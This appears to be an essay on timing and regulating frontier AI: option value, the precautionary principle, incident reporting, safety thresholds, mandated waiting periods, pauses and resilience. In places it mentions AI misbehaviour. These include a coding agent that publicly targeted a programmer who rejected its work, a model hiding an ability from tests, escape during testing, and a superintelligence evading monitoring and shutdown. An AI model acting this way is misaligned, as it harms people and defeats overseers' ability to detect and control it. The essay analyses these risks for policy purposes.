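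Suppose a road through a forest is worth $100 million. The forest is equally likely to be worth $40 million or $140 million, and people will know which in ten years. Its average value is $90 million, so a planner who compares averages cuts down the trees. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and build the road if it doesn't. Even if the delay reduces the road's value to $90 million, waiting is worth (140 + 90)/2, or $115 million, on average. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value".

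Both damage and precautions can be irreversible, so irreversibility does not always favour delaying a dangerous technology. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a power company cannot get its money back after installing equipment to clean its smoke. Such unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait, which weighs against the case for acting now to prevent irreversible damage.

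In Pindyck's main example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis values the benefits at $2.5 billion. In ten years people will learn whether each ton does half as much damage as they now think, or one and a half times as much. Waiting until then is better than acting now by $87 million, because there is an even chance that they will never have to spend the $2 billion. If the pollutant disappears naturally at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million.

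Pindyck also finds that more uncertainty can favour waiting. If the damage per ton will turn out to be either zero or double the current estimate, with the same average as before, the advantage of waiting in the main example grows to $506 million. People who wait can still adopt the policy in ten years if the news is bad, so the advantage depends on the money they save if the news is good. But if the bad case included a point of no return in year seven, adopting the policy in year ten would be useless, and a wider range of possible damage could be a reason to act sooner.

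### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The case for delay also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about technologies such as AI. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back.

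Each year without a disaster makes people slightly more confident that there won't be one. In an illustrative calculation, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning in the industries where it could do least damage. Adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

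Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more promising technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and if growth will be very fast, a few years' delay gives up little compared with the wealth to come. The result holds only if the possible damage is large compared with the benefits. Companies left alone in this model adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the best pace depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

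Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms come to light only when people use a technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 15% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 10 units of damage per period. Adopting it loses 0.5 on average in the first period (1 − 0.15 × 10). But full use reveals whether it is harmful, so people can keep it only if it isn't. If the second period is discounted by 10%, this adds an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, for a net gain of about 0.27. If adoption were irreversible, it would be best not to adopt the technology at all under the same assumptions.

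Gans is mainly concerned with harms like misinformation and job losses, which people would survive and could study. The argument doesn't apply to a technology whose first serious failure people might not survive. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach has the opposite weakness, since a year without problems in the laboratory may reveal very little about how millions of people will use a product.

The chance to learn more is therefore a reason to delay a technology when people can study it safely without using it widely, and when its spread would be hard to reverse. It is a reason to delay regulation when only wide use will reveal the harm, people can withdraw the technology afterwards, and the rule would be expensive to undo. Frontier AI partly fits both cases. Developers can test a model privately, but users of released models have found abilities that the developers missed. A company can switch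 off a model on its own computers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning and can't fully trust its motives. The rule with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the company may scale up a technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that goes more slowly than the cap keeps open the option of stopping if it gets bad news, which also helps the public. The cap only constrains a company that wants to go too fast. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But this assumes that someone can measure how far the technology has come and enforce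 the cap.

Extra time also helps only if people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final model 57 times safer than it would otherwise be. This would take at least 17 months even if developers used all their computing power for it, and development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

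Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's figures rely on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. On those assumptions, one way of keeping both promises cuts the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Someone who rejects the 75% will also reject the 8%, but can still accept that a pause without productive safety research mostly postpones the problem.

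### The precautionary principle

Environmental law deals with acting under uncertainty more directly, through the precautionary principle. The weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. This removes one argument for waiting but doesn't require any particular action. The strong form forbids a potentially dangerous activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The United Nations came close to this in the World Charter for Nature (1982), which stated that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harms.

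In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes them as following the precautionary principle and says no pause followed. The signatories wanted safety rules to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard close to the strong form of the principle.

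The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak form is sensible but obvious, while the strong form is paralysing because precautions carry risks of their own. If a country closes its nuclear plants, it may burn more coal, and if a regulator keeps a drug off the market, some patients may die for lack of it. A rule against taking any unproven risk therefore forbids both the activity and the ban on it. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 are an example of a harmful precaution. A halt to AI could likewise delay medical treatments, or let a reckless developer overtake a careful one.

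Several philosophers and scientists have replied by limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophes. Sunstein accepts a version of this too. He thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, with some attention to cost, when some possible outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can estimate their probability. Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) would reserve the principle for risks of ruin, because a gambler who has lost everything cannot make up for it with later bets.

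Stephen Gardiner gave more exact conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is reasonable if people cannot estimate the probabilities reliably, care relatively little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic, so that a far-fetched story isn't enough reason to forbid something.

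Mirror bacteria seem to meet these conditions. The benefits of creating them look small, and not creating them endangers nobody. AI is a much harder case because many people care a great deal about its possible benefits. The worst case of precaution could also be catastrophic, for instance if countries went to war over a ban on AI, or did without a system that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. When both worst cases are catastrophic, comparing them doesn't settle much, and people have to go back to estimating probabilities, however roughly.

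### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Five days earlier, seventeen academics had published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement on how much evidence such laws need. They wrote that for "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard. They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

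They recommended research on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency from developers and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific dangerous ability, to suitable responses. The blueprint is a good idea because people who disagree about whether an ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

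Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with its Bing chatbot. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and much of their funding comes from the companies that a law would regulate. Past experience can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had ties to industry that it did not disclose.

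They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to match them to the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The quotations do sound alike. But the past dangers they list all turned out to be real, and people who doubted false alarms presumably asked for more evidence in much the same words. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous.

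Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders run tests. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

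Critics worry that process rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, and that if the information they produce later persuades a government to go further, evidence will have shaped the policy. Their answer seems right for the largest companies. They are less convincing when they call the burden of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, because a threshold based on computing power or spending can become outdated and apply to much smaller developers.

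Both sides want transparency and early warning, so they disagree less than they appear to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Newsom, counted prediction and modelling as evidence alongside observed harm, and warned that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. The two sides still disagree about how soon governments should make rules on transparency and early warning compulsory, and neither has said exactly how much evidence would justify an expensive restriction.

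In the simple model, process rules work by raising *q*, the chance of a usable warning. With *p* at 5%, raising *q* from 20% to 80% cuts the average loss from waiting by nearly 3% of *L*. That could justify a lot of paperwork, even if most of it concerned harmless models. But a report raises *q* only if the office that receives it has the power and staff to act in time.

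## Which AI rules still help if the danger is recognised late?

A rule can make it more likely that people act in time by helping them recognise a danger earlier, speeding up their response, or pushing back the point of no return. If everybody misses the danger, a rule that requires incident reports doesn't help, because nobody thinks to write one, but a compulsory delay still holds back a model that everyone wrongly believes is safe.

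### Helping outsiders see the danger sooner

Outside testing is the most familiar way to recognise dangers earlier. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that included safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Auditors can find problems that a developer missed or preferred not to find, but only with tests that someone has thought of.

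Evaluators who work inside a company can look beyond the finished model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access". These evaluators would check whether the company trains and deploys its models as it says it does, and report incidents (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). METR's work inside Anthropic shows the value of such access, because it found an acceleration that was hard to see in public data.

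Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not fully delivered it, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets to protect. Amodei now wants a law requiring it, modelled on bank supervision. The conservative blog Hot Air complains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the likely evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Much of the piece is guilt by association, but few people have the necessary skills and many of them do know each other. Amodei's plan would allow government evaluators, which would help with independence, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group.

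When one company discovers an unexpected danger, incident reporting lets the others learn of it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. One claim in it might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident. If such a person did exploit a flaw with the model's help, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, even if nobody was harmed. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the model, and require all relevant developers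 to improve their safeguards.

Under this definition, the developer only has to notice that something it wrote down now looks less certain, which is much easier than foreseeing the disaster. But Ortega's proposal covers only models in public use, so it would miss an escape by a model still in testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for internal deployment.

The next problem is deciding which incidents deserve an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria and applies them to ten incidents, some only alleged.

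| Result | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate internationally | 5 | State-backed hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made at about 6,700 an hour |
| Send a lower-level alert | 2 | An exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | 3 | An alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |

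The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious role. The deepfakes qualified only because one criterion lets assessors add up many small harms with a common cause, as European financial regulators already do. The ricin case is more worrying because the first criterion depends on whether AI was a cause, which people may not know early in a real emergency. A poisoning plot might be the first sign that a model can help with weapons, and assessors following this procedure could dismiss it.

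Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) becomes a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, a country must tell the World Health Organization about a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want AI rules to require a report of even a single case of stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, or loss of control. Their test was small, involved judgment calls, and used incidents that people already knew about, so it is better evidence of where such criteria fail than of how often they would catch the next danger.

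### Deciding on the response beforehand

Once people recognise a danger, they can lose months arguing about what to do. Threshold-triggered commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", move that argument earlier. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

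In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. Acting on uncertainty in this way is sensible when people might recognise a danger late. A policy that required proof of the capability would have left the weaker safeguards in place while testing continued.

But the developer sets these thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems much like those in Tan's model of the race. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had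 not done so.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends vague and changeable commitments, because risk management as thorough as the nuclear industry's could take decades to develop. He compares these commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases, finds faults with and improves. He suggests that critics should ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This is good advice for a badly worded threshold but less convincing for a promise to stop, because the company will feel most pressure to revise that promise when it becomes expensive to keep.

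These commitments also depend on a test that detects the ability. If a model hides the ability, or nobody has thought to test for it, the prepared safeguards are not triggered. Zhang and colleagues accept that such policies may do little about the most novel threats.

Laws have made some of the commitments harder to abandon. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Both let companies choose their own thresholds. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, which is little for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. More usefully, the EU's voluntary code requires developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when they might pass it, so that the authorities can prepare.

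The European Commission can also enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as The Next Web described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a suspected risk. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model, either itself or through appointed experts. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or recall the model, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

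The Commission's power to have a model recalled under the EU AI Act should allow a considerably faster response than passing a new law. But the Commission has to suspect a danger first, and then needs time to support that suspicion with evidence. A recall also can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, and the Act's research exemption may cover a model that never leaves the company.

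China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from that September set out four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery. Officials therefore don't have to invent a chain of command during a crisis. In early 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, and regulators soon restricted it at state-owned firms and government agencies over data security concerns.

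OpenClaw was visible and fairly harmless, though, and China's mandatory checks before release mostly cover content, discrimination and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic abilities and to require safety policies with thresholds. Without these, regulators who respond quickly could still learn of a danger too late.

### Buying time before anyone knows what is wrong

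Regulators can count the calculations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. This makes the number a convenient threshold for regulation when nobody yet knows what a model will be able to do. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds only determine who has to obey the rules. To push back the point of no return, a government has to attach a cap or a compulsory delay to the threshold.

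The threshold also goes out of date, and can end up either too low or too high. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic has circulated draft legislation with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, although today's frontier models take about 10²⁷. That law could cover many models far from the frontier. But if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, developers will need only a hundredth as much after about four and a half years. A model trained with 10²⁵ calculations could then match one of today's frontier models, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it.

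Staged release limits the damage from misuse even if nobody has identified the danger. A developer gives a model to trusted users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and can withdraw it more easily if something goes wrong. This doesn't help if the model causes trouble inside the company, and it delays misuse only until somebody else releases a similar model. In November, according to Hot Air, a Chinese open-weight model came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

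Amodei wants to slow the process by which AI models help to build better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. A second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and to accept outside testing and resident evaluators. The government could block models that were too capable for their safeguards. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, probably with narrow exceptions for safety research. A government agency could extend the wait.

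The waiting period depends less than the other measures on recognising a particular danger. It applies to every much stronger model, whether or not its test results look worrying. It also has more effect as research speeds up, because its length is fixed in days. The table uses invented numbers, calculated on the assumption that a company makes no progress on the next model while it waits.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
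|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (four times as long) |

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six 90-day waits would total about 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

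The real delay would be shorter than that, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. A company might also improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". The time is much more useful if somebody spends it looking for problems. Anthropic says that when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

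David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he is quoted as arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits, but companies making small custom models cannot. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he had also argued in September that the labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

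Sacks's objection to audits is a good one if the law starts at 10²⁵ calculations. Amodei says the rules should fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies, so a higher threshold would suit both men. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly restrict the few companies with the strongest models. Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down voluntarily for six weeks, but it can't make its rivals do the same. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure that everybody complies. By early December, eleven weeks after his first essay, the United States had passed no such law, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

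Yudkowsky and Soares think slowing down is not enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers intend, and that people won't get a second attempt if the first fails. Nobody can say which step towards it will be the last safe one. They therefore want countries to stop now, by putting advanced chips under international monitoring and banning research into more powerful AI. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips for anyone who isn't monitored. Häggström similarly compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour doesn't help much if they don't know where the edge is.

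A halt that starts early enough would work even if every capability evaluation missed the danger. But it would be slow to adopt, because it requires more governments to give up more than other rules do, before there is any proof. A secret project could also break it, and better training methods would make small numbers of chips more useful. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Unless such a ban also limits chips or training, officials would have to judge how capable a model is, and they could miss the danger.

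Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose its benefits, and believes that Anthropic can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a one-sided pause, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included every relevant country. He also asks how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong about safety. That is a fair question, since the company's promise to stop if it is wrong depends on recognising the danger in time.

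### Preparing for a danger nobody has named

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world over decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also argued that policy should work across many possible futures. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, since everyone would then depend on those companies never making a mistake.

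In their phishing example, an AI can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, but a spam filter or a bank's fraud checks can stop the theft whoever wrote the message. Defences outside the model like these also work against an AI that nobody tested properly. The same is true of moving to post-quantum encryption before anyone announces which ciphers are weak, or keeping spare capacity to make vaccines.

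In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take account of how far AI had advanced by November 2026. They now call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving rapidly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect human institutions to limit the speed of its effects, and they consider resilience the most neglected protection.

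The usual reply is that resilience only works if people can survive the first failure. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* applies this to compensation law. It argues that insurance, bonds and liability can deal with a chemical plant explosion because somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, but that only rules that apply beforehand are useful against extinction, since nobody could pay for it.

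Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, and argue that people can prevent a very capable system from doing catastrophic damage by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. If they are right, strong defences make the first failure less likely to be fatal and may postpone the point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence could get around all of these defences. The two sides disagree mainly about how much an extremely capable system could do against a well-prepared world, and accidents with weaker systems can't settle that.

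Resilience also protects some things much better than others. Companies can patch software within days if they are ready, and clean indoor air slows an airborne infection even if nobody has identified it. But Adamala and colleagues doubted that anyone could protect whole ecosystems from a mirror bacterium, even with years of warning.
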